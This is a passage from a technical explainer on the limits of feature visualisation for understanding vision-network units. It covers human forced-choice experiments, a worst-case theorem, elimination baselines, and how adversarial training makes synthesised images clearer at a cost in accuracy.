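The results provide less evidence about synthesised images. Only the third experiment included any, and it combined them with photographs. Accuracy was lower than in the first experiment for both neurons and directions, though the groups of participants were different. So the results are decent evidence that dictionary directions are better targets than neurons, particularly in deep layers, but not that images synthesised for those directions are good explanations.

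### Whether the network treats the picture like a photograph

Even when a unit responds to one kind of thing and a picture shows that thing clearly, the network may arrive at its response in an unusual way. Geirhos and colleagues used their rigged networks to show that visualisations can change with no real change in how a network handles photographs. They looked for a similar disconnect in an ordinary GoogLeNet by comparing how it processes photographs and synthesised images.

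The researchers used the last layer because each unit there corresponds to a known class. If a picture for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They picked ten classes at random, made ten images for each with the Distill method, and recorded the activations in GoogLeNet's layers. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

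For each layer, they computed the Spearman correlation between the activations for two images. This correlation depends only on the order of the values, so it is 1 if both images rank all the neurons in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They averaged it over three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class (r_same), two photographs of different classes (r_diff), and a photograph with a visualisation of its class (r_vis). The final score is

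(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

If the three averages were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.32, the score would be 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. A score of 1 means the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

Through the first two thirds of the network, the score stayed near 0, meaning that a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

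The low scores in early layers aren't surprising, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may have different edges and textures from a photograph. Similarity was also low in many middle layers, including some that people describe as detecting parts of objects, and this result is more serious. The rise in similarity near the end of the network is weak evidence for the method, since the ascent maximises a logit computed from the last of these layers.

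The score compares neurons position by position, so a picture with paws in unusual places can score badly even if the "paw" channel responds to it. The subject of a photograph tends to be near the centre, while the Distill method often scatters fragments over the whole image, so some of the gap may come from layout. The score also divides by how much more alike photographs of the same class are than photographs of different classes, which can be a very small number. The researchers left out layers where this difference was below 0.01.

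Geirhos and colleagues point out that passing the check would not prove a visualisation is faithful. A natural exemplar passes automatically because it is a photograph. Failing the check is more informative. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at natural exemplars too.

### How little a maximum reveals

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a viewer could safely conclude from a perfect visualisation. In their setting, a unit is a function f that maps an image to an activation, with pixel values and activations all between 0 and 1. The viewer gets the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations, f_max and f_min. The viewer may use any rule to predict the activation for every other image.

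One simple rule is to guess the value halfway between f_min and f_max every time. Its error can never exceed half the range. The main theorem says that no rule can guarantee anything better, even if the viewer knows that f is a neural network. For every rule and every f, there is another neural network f′ with the same visualisation for which

max over x of |f′(x) − prediction(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

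A unit with a single input pixel shows why. Suppose its activation has a minimum of 0 when the pixel is black (0) and a maximum of 1 when it is white (1). Two functions can both rise from 0 to 1 between these extremes, yet for a grey pixel of 0.5, one gives 0.01 and the other 0.99. Their visualisations are identical, so any prediction for the grey pixel is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of the functions. The viewer can't even tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The published proof uses functions with flat stretches, which widens the gap between them to the full range.

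Knowing that f is a neural network doesn't help, because a large enough network can compute both of these functions. Knowing that someone trained it doesn't help either, because for each function there are training data that would lead to it. Stronger assumptions about f change the answer only in some cases:

| What the viewer knows about f | What a visualisation guarantees |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network, trained or not | No better than guessing halfway |
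| It is made of linear pieces, or only ever rises or only ever falls | No better than guessing halfway |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | The worst error can't always be below a quarter of the range |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | Useful only if the rate is small |
| It is linear with several inputs | No guarantee in general |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Exact prediction |

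The theorem concerns the worst case. For a given visualisation, there is some function for which the viewer's rule fails on some image, which doesn't have to be a photograph. People can still use visualisations of GoogLeNet units to predict activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a viewer's habits of interpretation may happen to suit those units, but they argue that the viewer cannot know this in advance. It is an open question whether ordinary training on ordinary photographs tends to produce units that suit human viewers, and they note that answering it would require a much better theory of what training produces.

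### Units with a simpler structure

The theorem leaves room for networks whose structure rules out the awkward functions. One possible restriction is a limit L on how fast the activation can change, relative to the largest change in any pixel. In the one-pixel example, both functions require L to be nearly 2. If the viewer knows that L is 1.2, the activation at 0.5 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If L is 1, the function must be a straight line, and the visualisation determines it completely.

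The same limit helps much less when an image has more pixels. Suppose an image has two pixels, and compare a unit that outputs the brighter value with one that outputs the darker value. Both have L = 1, and both output 0 for an all-black image and 1 for an all-white one. But if one pixel is white and the other black, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. (The first unit also reaches its maximum on this image, but mixing 1% of each function into the other removes such ties and barely narrows the gap.) So making a network respond more gradually, as adversarial training tries to do, can't by itself guarantee that a visualisation predicts the response to other images.

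Linear units have a different problem when the only limit is that pixels must stay between 0 and 1. The best image sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0, so it shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser can fix this. If the ascent limits the image's energy, the best image is proportional to the weights, as in the example with 101 components. A computer would then be able to work out the unit's response to any image from that picture and the two extreme activations. But 90% of the picture's energy in that example is static, so a visualisation can determine a unit's behaviour completely and still be useless to a human viewer.

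Geirhos and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory, that people should find more linear units easier to interpret. They took 84 GoogLeNet units for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured how well people could tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones. For each unit, they started the ascent from 20 photographs that activate it strongly and measured the angle between successive gradients. For an exactly linear unit, the gradient never changes, so the angle is zero.

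Units with smaller angles over the first few steps tended to have higher interpretability scores (Spearman correlation −0.36, p = 0.001), but the correlation weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps. A second measure, the ascent path's distance from a straight line, was unrelated to the scores (correlation 0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and the positive result needs repeating on other networks because only one of the two measures correlated with the scores. They propose enforcing more linearity through the architecture or a regulariser, which would show whether linearity makes units easier to interpret or merely tends to occur in units that are easy to interpret for other reasons.

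## Measuring whether people learn anything from the images

The worst-case theorem of Geirhos and colleagues does not show how much people learn from visualisations of units produced by ordinary training. The interpretability scores they compared with linearity come from an experimental task designed to measure this.

### The forced-choice task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the task to find out whether people can predict the activations of units inside a network. Their units were channels of GoogLeNet, with each channel's activation averaged over all positions in the image. One trial goes like this:

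1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly on one side of the screen, and nine with the lowest activations on the other.
2. Two new photographs, called query images, appear in the middle. One activates the unit strongly and the other activates it weakly.
3. The participant picks the query image that they think activates the unit more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
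4. The program shows the correct answer.

Depending on the condition, the references are either photographs from ImageNet or images synthesised with the Distill method. A control condition has no references. The query images are always photographs, because the researchers wanted to know whether the references explain how a unit behaves on ordinary images.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 80%, for example, would mean the participant knew the answer in 60% of trials. This conversion is rough because people often have partial knowledge.

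Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. They ranked 50,000 photographs from highest to lowest activation, then took the strong query image from places 91 to 110 and the weak one from the bottom 20. A high score therefore shows that people can tell the extremes apart, not that they can predict the activation for any photograph.

### Photographs against synthesised images

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 82% (±4) of trials with synthesised references and 92% (±2) with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors in percentage points. By the formula above, they knew the answer in about 64% and 84% of trials. Without references they were close to chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster, and more confident, with photographs than with synthesised references.

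The researchers had included photographs only as a baseline and didn't expect them to do better than the synthesised images. One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references, because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to help people understand how a unit behaves on natural images. They add that supporters of synthesis often see its independence from natural images as a strength, because it should show more precisely what a unit responds to. This reply is fair if the question is predictive value, but it leaves open whether the synthesised images lack the relevant information or present it in a form that people find hard to compare with a photograph.

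The synthesised reference images also activated the unit more strongly than the photographs did, nearly always by a factor of about ten. The researchers tried stopping the ascent once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number and type of reference images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the original comparison online with 260 crowd workers, using only one type of channel.

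| Experiment | Photographs | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment, nine strong and nine weak references | 92% | 82% |
| Second laboratory experiment, nine strong and nine weak references | 91% | 72% |
| Second laboratory experiment, one strong reference | 73% | 64% |
| Online repetition, nine strong and nine weak references | 84% | 65% |

People were more accurate with photographs than with synthesised images in every comparison, but how much the synthesised images help is unclear. With the same arrangement of references, accuracy with synthesised images ranged from 65% to 82%, equivalent to knowing the answer in 30% to 64% of trials and guessing in the rest. The experiments used different people and different units, and either difference could explain the range.

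Expertise probably makes little difference. In the second experiment, 10 of the 23 participants knew about convolutional networks, and they did no better than the other 13. Choosing units for their clear pictures, rather than at random, also had little effect. The difference wasn't significant for either kind of reference image alone, although an analysis that combined the two found a small effect.

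Results for single units are noisier, because only ten people judged each one in the first experiment. For one unit, four of the ten answered correctly with synthesised images and nine with photographs. For another unit it was the other way round. Borowski and colleagues suspect that a unit becomes difficult to judge when its reference images are too varied. If so, synthesised images and photographs can fail on different units, which is a reason to look at both.

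### Covering part of a photograph

The forced-choice task barely tests the main supposed advantage of synthesised images, which is that they separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who thinks it responds to dogs' noses will still choose a photograph of a dog over one of a car.

After comments along these lines from reviewers and audiences, Zimmermann and colleagues designed a task that uses a single photograph. They took a photograph that strongly activates the unit and covered part of it with a plain square 90 pixels wide, about 16% of the image. A program tried every position for the square and kept the two copies with the highest and lowest activation. Participants saw nine strongly activating reference images and had to pick the copy that activates the unit more. For the dog unit, they would need to know that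 covering the nose lowers the activation less than covering the eyes.

The researchers tested 18 GoogLeNet units with five groups of 50 crowd workers. Each group saw a different kind of reference:

| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. It still scored 60%, so people can often guess which part of a photograph matters without knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object scores 63%, as does always choosing the copy in which the hidden pixels vary less. Synthesised images therefore improved on these rules, which ignore the network, by only about 4 points.

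Two of the researchers did all the trials themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so careless participants can't explain the low scores.

A bigger worry is that the task may be a poor way to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The partly blurred photographs keep only the patch that matters most to the unit sharp, so they show exactly where the answer is in each reference, yet they helped no more than anything else did. Some trials may also have been nearly impossible because the two squares reduced the activation by similar amounts; accuracy tended to rise as the difference between the copies grew. A square of fixed size also can't neatly cover a small or oddly shaped feature.

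Synthesised images showed no advantage over ordinary photographs in this experiment, even though it was designed around the main argument for synthesis. This doesn't prove that synthesised images contain no causal information.

### Nine networks

These experiments used only GoogLeNet, a 2014 network that is small by modern standards. Researchers had reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to understand, because a network with more units has less need for superposition, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

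Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by repeating the original forced-choice task on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks for problems such as inattention and rushed answers.

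Photographs were more helpful than synthesised images in all seven networks for which the researchers tested both. With photographs, accuracy was about 80% for every network. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets gave higher scores, and ConvNeXt-B and the ImageNet-trained vision transformer did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Only adversarial training made synthesised images notably more helpful, and it did so for a ResNet-50, though photographs still helped more.

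With synthesised images, scores tended to fall as the networks' ImageNet accuracy rose. More accurate networks may have units that are harder to understand, or the method may produce worse images for newer networks, even with the researchers' automatic settings. Seven networks are too few to separate the two explanations.

The study could also have missed a modest benefit of scale. The researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two networks, the smallest difference they considered relevant in practice.

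With photographs, people's confident answers were correct more often than their unsure ones for almost all the networks, but with synthesised images this was true for two networks at most. People's confidence therefore gives them little warning when they misread a synthesised image.

Some units were much easier for people to understand than others in the same network, and the researchers looked for properties that would predict which. A unit's depth in the network generally didn't help, except in the two networks trained on 400 million images, where later layers scored higher. It made no reliable difference whether a unit's activation was concentrated in one part of the image, or whether the unit responded to few images or many. Units that were easy to understand from photographs were often not easy from synthesised images, so ease of understanding depends partly on the kind of reference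 image and not only on the unit. The correlation between a unit's scores with the two kinds of image was 0.46 for WideResNet-50 but only 0.11 for ResNet-50.

### Less extreme photographs

All the scores so far come from query images with extreme activations. The researchers also ran harder versions for ResNet-50 and for a ResNet-50 trained on the 400 million images. They kept the same references but took the strong query image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and chose a weak one that was less extreme to match.

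Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but in a collection of 1.2 million, about 12,000 others activate it even more, so it may look quite unlike the nine references. With synthesised references, accuracy for ResNet-50 was close to chance on a harder version of the task.

This comparison might be unfair if the most extreme photographs form a group of their own, because the references would then show one thing that activates the unit and the harder query images another. To check, the researchers plotted the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth peak for each. This suggests there is no separate group, but doesn't rule one out. A unit that responds to both cats and cars could also have a single peak if the two kinds of photograph produce overlapping activations.

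The units that people found easiest with extreme query images didn't reliably stay easy with less extreme ones, as we would expect from the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues. A good score on the standard task is therefore weak evidence that anyone understands how the unit behaves on typical photographs.

### Choosing by elimination

Some participants in the first laboratory study said they used elimination, ruling out the query image that resembled the weakly activating references and choosing the other one. *Local vs distributed representations* later tried to remove this shortcut.

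Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the shortcut helps. In trials from the comparison of nine networks, they kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which should reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. If the task measured only understanding, people should have scored 50%.

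They scored 60.0% (95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%) for ResNet-50 and 53.6% (51.3–55.9%) for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Both scores are significantly above chance, and the intervals don't overlap. So the baseline for this task should be set separately for each network rather than at 50%.

The original scores with photographs were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly easier to understand. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking.

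The reversal is less certain than the difference between the baselines. ViT-B/32's new lead is 3.4 points. If we treat every response as independent and count the 2,520 responses that each network received in the original study, the margin of error on that lead is about 3.7 points. The result also depends on how we correct the scores. A network with a baseline of 60% leaves only 40 points to gain, while one with a baseline of 53.6% leaves 46.4. Dividing each network's gain by the room it had gives

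ResNet-50: (83 − 60.0) / (100 − 60.0) = 57.5%

ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 56.9%

By this measure the two networks are nearly tied, with ResNet-50 slightly ahead. The control is therefore a good reason to ignore the original 3-point difference, but not to conclude that the vision transformer is easier to understand.

Photographs helped participants more than synthesised images even when there were no weakly activating references to use for elimination. In part of the second laboratory experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed only strongly activating references, and participants scored 73% with a single photograph and 64% with a single synthesised image. The size of the advantage in the standard task is less certain, because Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs as references. A query image of a monkey is probably easier to eliminate when the weak references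 are photographs of monkeys than when they are synthesised images, which may account for some of the 10 to 19 point advantage.

The occlusion experiment isn't affected, because it used no weakly activating references and had its own measured baseline, the 60% scored by people who saw no references.

The finding that scale doesn't help is now weaker, because only two of the nine networks have a measured baseline. If a small network had a baseline of 60% and a large one had 50%, equal scores of 80% would hide a 10-point advantage for the large one, which is the difference the original study was designed to detect. However, Colin and colleagues found separate evidence against a benefit of scale. In new tests with no second image to eliminate, they found no link between how capable six vision transformers were and how well people understood them.

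Accuracy may also drop with harder query images partly because it is harder to answer by eliminating the weak image when it comes from nearer the middle of the ranking. If so, scores on the easy version overstated how much people understood, and the conclusion that they understand little about moderate activations still stands.

### Prediction and practical use

All of these tasks measure predictive value, and a person could do well on them without being able to do anything useful with the images. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the images help with other applications, such as comparing networks.

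Synthesised images might be more useful than photographs for debugging. Suppose someone trains a classifier to output "ostrich" whenever a small blue star appears in the image. If no photograph in the dataset contains such a star, none of them can reveal the fault, but gradient ascent on the "ostrich" logit might produce an image with the star in it. When researchers implant the fault themselves, they also know the correct answer, so they can count how many people find it from the images, which the forced-choice task can't measure.

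### Scores without participants

Experiments with people are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop an automatic score, which they hoped could eventually be used in training to produce networks with units that people understand.

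In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel proposed an automatic score in *Measuring per-unit interpretability at scale without humans*. According to Colin and colleagues, it replaces the participant's judgement with a measure of how similar pairs of images look. The idea is that if the images that strongly activate a unit clearly resemble one another, a person should also be able to pick out another such image. The score correlates with people's results. It also showed that networks differ mainly in a minority of units that are very hard to interpret, which Colin and colleagues connect with superposition. An average over 84 units could easily miss such a difference.

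A score that agrees with people's answers on the forced-choice task may also share the task's flaws. If the score is higher for units whose weakly activating photographs are easy to eliminate, a network trained to maximise it could improve by making those photographs more alike, without making it any clearer what strongly activates its units. For the same reason, researchers who use the forced-choice task to show that a new training method makes units clearer need to measure the elimination baseline again after training.

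## Adversarial training

Researchers developed adversarial training to protect classifiers against attack, and its effect on feature visualisation was a by-product.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here x is a training photograph, y is its label, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training set. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each photograph with the highest loss that a small perturbation δ can cause:

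min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The number ε limits the size of the perturbation, which researchers usually measure with the L2 norm or the L∞ norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An L2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels, while an L∞ limit allows only small changes, but to every pixel.

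Training on random perturbations would be much easier, but Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that random noise has to be very strong to fool most networks.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The training program approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, is here a gradient ascent on the image with the loss as its target. After each step, the program shrinks the perturbation back to size ε if it has grown too large. With an L2 limit, the full training loop is:

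```
repeat for each batch of labelled photographs:
    for each photograph x with label y:
        δ ← random perturbation with |δ| ≤ ε
        repeat K times:
            g ← derivative of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ ← δ + α g / |g|
            if |δ| > ε:  δ ← ε δ / |δ|
        clip x + δ to the valid range of pixel values
    θ ← θ − (learning rate) × (average derivative of
             L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ)
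```

The inner loop changes the image while keeping the weights fixed, as feature visualisation does, and the last step then updates the weights with the perturbed images held fixed. Each inner step needs its own forward and backward pass, so training with K = 7 takes several times as long as ordinary training.

### Why it might help

The inner loop finds the kind of faint, meaningless pattern that feature visualisation uses in a standard network, and the weight update makes the network less sensitive to it. If this works, fewer such patterns can raise the activation, so feature visualisation has to make larger, more visible changes to the image.

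*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) explains adversarial training in terms of invariance. People still recognise an object after a small perturbation, so a network that has to ignore the same perturbations is more likely to rely on features that people use too. By choosing which perturbations to train against, the researcher builds in an assumption about which changes leave an object the same, much as convolutional layers build in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves.

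This explanation suggests the benefit should depend on the type of data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that in image classification, robust features are often easier for people to interpret, but that other types of data lack this match between robust features and patterns people can perceive.

The argument also has a gap, because adversarial training only controls the network's behaviour within a distance ε of the training photographs, while a visualisation may start from noise and end much further away. The training objective does not guarantee that the network will ignore meaningless patterns at that distance.

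### The 101 components as a classifier

The example with 101 components shows how the objective can remove static. Suppose the unit now separates two classes, choosing the first if its output is positive and the second if it is negative. The signs of the fine components, which earlier varied independently from image to image, now depend on the class. In the first class, the smooth component is 1 and each fine component is 0.05, and in the second all the signs are reversed. The fine detail is still faint, but it now helps to tell the classes apart.

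Define the margin as the output for an image of the first class, and as minus the output for an image of the second. A positive margin means a correct answer. With the original weights, the margin is

1.0 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 × 0.05 = 2.5

If the weights on fine detail were zero, the margin would be only 1.0. A larger margin means a smaller loss, so ordinary training keeps the fine detail.

Suppose an attacker may change each component by up to ε = 0.1. The worst perturbation shifts every component against the correct class, which lowers the margin by 0.1 × (1.0 + 0.3 × 100) = 3.1. Without the fine weights, it lowers the margin by only 0.1. The table also gives the loss, using the common formula log(1 + e^(−margin)).

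| Weight on each fine component | Clean margin | Clean loss | Worst-case margin | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.08 | −0.6 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.34 |

The classifier that uses fine detail is more accurate on clean images than one that doesn't, but it gets every attacked image wrong. Adversarial training therefore teaches the classifier not to use fine detail, and fine detail's share of the visualisation's energy falls from 90% to zero.

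A random perturbation wouldn't have this effect. If each component moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the margin typically changes by about 0.3 instead of 3.1. The classifier with fine detail would still be well ahead.

The outcome also depends on ε. In the worst case, a component of size d and weight w contributes w(d − ε) to the margin. Any positive weight on a fine component of size 0.05 therefore lowers the worst-case margin when ε is greater than 0.05 and raises it when ε is smaller. At ε = 0.04, adversarial training would keep the fine detail. Training removes components that are weak compared with the perturbation, whether they are static or meaningful detail, so it would also remove a faint texture that people use.

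In this calculation, the attacker has a separate limit for each component, which resembles an L∞ limit, although a real one applies to pixels. An L2 limit works differently. The worst perturbation is then proportional to the weights, and the worst-case margin is

clean margin − ε|w|

where |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a linear model, an L2 limit therefore only penalises the overall size of the weights, however they are spread over the components. Among weights of the same overall size, the best choice is whichever gives the largest clean margin, whatever the value of ε.

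The clean margin per unit of |w| is 1.00 with no fine weights, 1.12 with fine weights of 0.05 and 0.79 with fine weights of 0.3. An L2 limit might therefore reduce the fine weights, but it gives no reason to remove them. The main experiments on visualisation used an L2 limit and nonlinear networks, so this example can't establish what happens in those experiments.

### Clear pictures without a regulariser

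Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". For the robust networks, they used an L2 limit of ε = 3.0 and seven inner steps of length 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel image, changes each value by about 0.008, or 2 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

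| Network | Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Restricted ImageNet | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Robust | Restricted ImageNet | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| Standard | ImageNet | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust | ImageNet | 57.90% | 35.16% |

They then maximised single activations in the penultimate layer, starting from photographs or noise and taking 200 steps of length 1. They capped the total change at 1,000, which 200 such steps can't reach, and used no smoothness penalty, random transformations or learned prior.

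For the standard network, the result often looked like the starting image, and otherwise it usually contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. The robust network produced recognisable patterns, and each unit produced the same kind of pattern from every starting image, including noise. If the program started from a photograph and stopped as soon as the chosen activation was the largest in the layer, it added the pattern and kept the rest of the scene. One unit added stripes to whatever was in the picture, and another added red limbs.

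A second experiment addresses the gap in the argument about small perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues used representation inversion, changing one photograph until its penultimate-layer activations matched those of another, the target. With the standard network, the changed image could match the target's activations almost exactly while still looking like the starting photograph, but with the robust network it came to resemble the target. The robust network also produced this resemblance when the target belonged to a class it had never trained on.

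They repeated the experiment with a limit on how much the image could change. The standard network's activations came close to the target after a small change, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was far larger than the ε used in training. Adversarial training therefore changed the network's behaviour well outside the region that the objective covers. This result is easier to trust than the pictures alone because it rests on measured distances.

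Engstrom and colleagues also compared their robust network's images with regularised images from standard networks. For GoogLeNet, they reproduced penultimate-layer images from *Feature Visualization*, which says that neurons in that layer don't seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas. For VGG16, they made new images with jitter and random rotation. They judged that both sets looked better than unregularised images but were still much harder to recognise than the robust network's.

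This comparison changes several things at once, because GoogLeNet and VGG16 have different architectures from ResNet-50. The nine broad classes of Restricted ImageNet might also lead to simpler features than a thousand narrow ones, though the results for full ImageNet were nearly the same. The comparison lacks a standard ResNet-50 visualised with good regularisers.

The pictures from robust networks are made without a regulariser, so everything in them comes from the network and the starting image. A viewer therefore can't mistake a regulariser's effects for properties of the network. Adversarial training does add an assumption about human vision, but this assumption affects the weights, so it changes the network's predictions as well as its pictures.

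### A cheaper attack

The inner loop makes adversarial training computationally intensive, so it matters whether clear pictures require finding the worst-case perturbation accurately. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) replaced the loop's usual seven steps with one. Earlier single-step training had left networks open to stronger attacks, but other researchers had since found that starting from a random perturbation largely solved this for L∞ limits. Goodwin and colleagues extended the method to L2 limits, using a step of length 1.5ε.

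On Restricted ImageNet with two graphics cards, 150 passes through the training set took 17.7 hours with ordinary training. Adversarial training took 39.8 hours with one inner step and would have taken an estimated 127.5 hours with seven. The network trained with one step was more accurate under weak attacks than the one trained with seven, but less accurate under strong ones.

Its visualisations of the penultimate layer also had distinct patterns, while the standard network's looked like noise. Goodwin and colleagues describe its visualisations as "slightly less complex" than the seven-step network's. Engstrom and colleagues had released the seven-step network, so the two also differed in details such as the length of training. Judged by eye, a rough version of the worst case seems to be enough for most of the improvement.

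*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) also makes the comparison by eye, using CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel images in ten classes. Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training again gave textured patterns whatever the starting image.

### Measuring the improvement

All of these comparisons depend on researchers looking at pictures, mostly of units in the penultimate layer, which are unusually close to the class labels. Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, gives two examples from robust networks. One unit's picture had features of frogs, and the photographs that activated it most all showed frogs. Another's had a texture typical of starfish, and its top photographs all showed starfish. These pictures seem faithful, but a viewer may learn little from them beyond the name of a class, and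 units in earlier layers have no such names.

Boychev also measured the difference using FID, which is lower when the class visualisations are more like real images.

| Images | FID on CIFAR-10 | FID on 150 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| From the standard network | 152.29 | 237.53 |
| From the robust network | 88.25 | 81.2 |
| Real images | 5.39 | 7.62 |

A stronger image prior can't explain the difference, because the drawing procedure was the same for both networks. The procedure did use some information from real images, since each run started from a random image with the average colours and correlations of its class. The study was small, with one network of each kind per dataset and no human participants.

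The best evidence on predictive value comes from Zimmermann and colleagues' forced-choice comparison of nine networks, which included a standard and a robust ResNet-50. They tested 84 randomly chosen units in each, from layers throughout the network, and used the same regularised drawing procedure for both. The earlier work lacked this comparison.

With synthesised reference images, people did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and Zimmermann and colleagues call the increase substantial. People also did significantly better on the robust network than on four of the other five networks tested with synthesised images. The benefit of adversarial training therefore shows up in people's predictions, isn't limited to the penultimate layer, and adds to what regularisers achieve.

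The exception was GoogLeNet, a standard network whose score didn't differ significantly from the robust network's. Researchers tuned the drawing procedure largely on GoogLeNet, and it may also suit robust networks. If so, better settings would help the other standard networks too.

Photographs still helped people far more than synthesised pictures did, even for the robust network. But with photographs, people scored about the same on all nine networks, and most of the differences weren't significant. If adversarial training had made the units themselves much easier to understand, people should have scored higher on the robust network with photographs too. It seems mainly to improve how well a synthesised picture conveys what a unit responds to.

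It is less clear whether robustness caused the gain. Robust networks are usually less accurate than standard ones, and scores with synthesised images tended to fall as accuracy rose, so results from a single robust network can't separate the effect of robustness from that of lower accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this network only on the easiest version of the task. Nobody has measured how often people can answer by elimination for this network, so some of its advantage could come from weakly activating images that are easier to rule out.

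### The cost in accuracy

In the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, the standard network misclassified about 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and the robust one about 42%. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy dropped less, but the error rate still almost quadrupled, from 2.0% to 7.6%. The accuracy of Boychev's networks for 150 ImageNet classes fell from 70.1% to 55.8%.

In the 101-component example, the benefit of adversarial training comes from removing fine detail, but this also lowers accuracy on clean images because the detail helps to classify them. Engstrom and colleagues likewise cite work suggesting that adversarial examples exploit patterns that help to predict the class. If so, a robust network loses accuracy partly because it doesn't use helpful information that people can't see, and better training may not be able to prevent all of that loss.

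Later robust networks are much more accurate. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four with an L∞ limit of 4/255. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the results were:

| Robust network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
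| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The two largest robust networks do slightly better on clean images than the standard ResNet-50 from 2019, although a sample of 1,000 leaves a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. They also have about eight times as many weights, and larger networks do better under ordinary training too. The figures therefore show that a robust network can now be a good classifier, but not that adversarial training has stopped reducing accuracy.

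### Do later robust networks see as people do?

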